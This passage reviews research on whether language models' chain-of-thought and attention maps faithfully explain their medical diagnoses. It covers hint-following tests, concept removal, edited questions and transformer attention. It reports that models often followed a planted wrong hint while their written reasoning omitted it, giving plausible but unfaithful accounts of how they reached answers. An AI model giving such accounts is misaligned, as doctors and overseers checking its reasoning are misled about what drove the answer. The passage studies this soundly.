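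Hints produce the clearest failures. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) added a line such as "The correct answer is option B" to 100 MedQA questions. When the hint was wrong, ChatGPT-5 followed it 74% of the time, Claude 4.1 Opus 80% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 85%. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, and the other two almost never did. An explanation that discusses only the patient's symptoms is misleading if the hint determined the answer.

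These explanations could still have influenced the answers. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) found that, in several settings, reasoning written after a hint had a causal effect on the answer even when it didn't mention the hint. An explanation can therefore leave out an important cause and still describe part of the process.

Afolabi and colleagues also asked the models to quote the passage behind each reasoning step, then blanked out one passage at a time. Only about 10% of these changes altered the answer, and over all the questions they lowered accuracy by 1 to 5 points. The team reports that blanking out passages helped more often than it harmed, which would suggest that the cited steps were not the real reasons. However, they calculated the rate of improvement only for questions the model had originally got wrong, and ChatGPT-5 had only eight of these.

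Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test with six models and 150 questions. Each model named the clinical concepts behind its answer, and the team removed them from the question one at a time. Removing a concept changed the answer 23.3% of the time overall, 21.2% for correct answers and 39.8% for wrong ones. The team interprets this as a sign that correct answers can come from shortcuts.

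The lower figure may have arisen because a correct diagnosis often has several findings in its favour, so it *should* survive the loss of one. A wrong answer may be only slightly favoured over the alternatives, so almost any edit could change it. In the same study, paraphrasing the question changed an average of about 22% of the models' answers, nearly as many as removing a concept. The test therefore can't show which of the cited concepts mattered. Bolla and colleagues caution that it measures how sensitive the output is and does not reveal the model's internal workings.

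In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) checked whether a model's explanation responds to a change in the question. They edited medical questions by reversing a severity, negating a finding or changing the patient's age or sex. In 72.9% of cases, the model neither mentioned the change in its reasoning nor changed its answer. For example, when they changed "acute mountain sickness" to "chronic mountain sickness", Llama 3.1 8B still reasoned about the acute form.

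Keeping the same answer was usually reasonable, since two clinicians judged the original answer still defensible for 98.5% of the edited questions they reviewed. The models' failure to mention the edit is more worrying, although a model could use a detail without writing it down. The team therefore also altered the reasoning text and let the models continue from the altered version. Accuracy barely changed, with 11 of the 14 models staying within 1.6 points.

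This shows that the models didn't need their written reasoning for these questions, because they could still see the question and solve it again. In the nine models that Xu and colleagues tested with and without step-by-step reasoning, answering directly was more accurate by a median of only 0.4 points. *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026) also found that step-by-step prompting lowered accuracy on medical questions. Written reasoning might matter more for a long, confusing record that a model can't diagnose in one step.

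Xu and colleagues call reasoning "decorative" if it doesn't drive the answer, and distinguish this from unfaithful reasoning, which misdescribes what drove the answer. Decorative reasoning can still help a doctor check the answer. If a model's explanation overlooks the normal lipase, the doctor has a good reason to recheck the diagnosis, regardless of how the model reached it.

### Whether attention is necessary

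Attention to a finding doesn't show that a model uses it correctly, but it might seem that a model must at least attend to a finding in order to use it. Whether this is true depends on what counts as attention:

| Meaning of "attends to the finding" | Necessary for using it? |
|---|---|
| Any head gives it any weight, in any layer and from any later position | Yes, if softmax attention is the only way to move information between positions |
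| At least one head gives it a large weight | No, because small weights can have a large effect |
| It has a high average weight when the model answers | No, because later tokens may already carry the information |

The first version follows from the design of the transformer. Suppose no later position gives any attention weight to the lipase result in any layer. After the first attention step, the vectors at those positions contain nothing from the result. The feed-forward step can't add it, because it processes each position separately, and later layers can't add it for the same reasons. The answer would then be the same for "Lipase normal" and "Lipase high", as long as both take up the same number of tokens.

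Softmax gives a positive weight to every token that a position can attend to, including every full stop in the record. A positive weight therefore can't distinguish findings that the model uses from those it ignores. In hybrid models, a finding can influence the output even without a softmax weight, because linear-attention layers can carry it forward.

When a model uses a finding, it is probably common for at least one head to give that finding a large weight, but the model's design doesn't require it. A small weight can still matter if the value vector is long, and many small weights can add up.

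Published attention maps usually use something closer to the third version, which has the most exceptions. For example, Pruthi and colleagues' BERT model kept using pronouns that received almost none of its measured attention. A model can also use information that has no tokens of its own. If a long record never mentions fever, a model might reasonably treat this as weak evidence against an infection, but there is no word "fever" for it to attend to. Low attention on a map therefore does not show that a model ignored a finding.

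### Using attention to decide what to test

Attention is still useful for choosing which findings to test, because a single run gives weights for the whole record. Researchers can remove an irrelevant detail that gets high attention, or change an abnormal scan result that gets little, and see whether the diagnosis changes.

A hospital could use the same signals to decide which records a doctor should review. A false alarm about a neglected scan takes the doctor a few minutes to check. Skipping the review because the attention map looks sensible is much riskier, since a model can attend to all the right findings and misread them.

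A model can also use findings that it attends to only weakly, so researchers should test a random sample of those too. If they change 60 randomly chosen low-attention findings, one at a time, and the diagnosis never changes, then probably fewer than 5% of such findings would change it in similar records. If the diagnosis changes often, the attention map leaves out too many of the findings that model uses to be a good guide for testing it.
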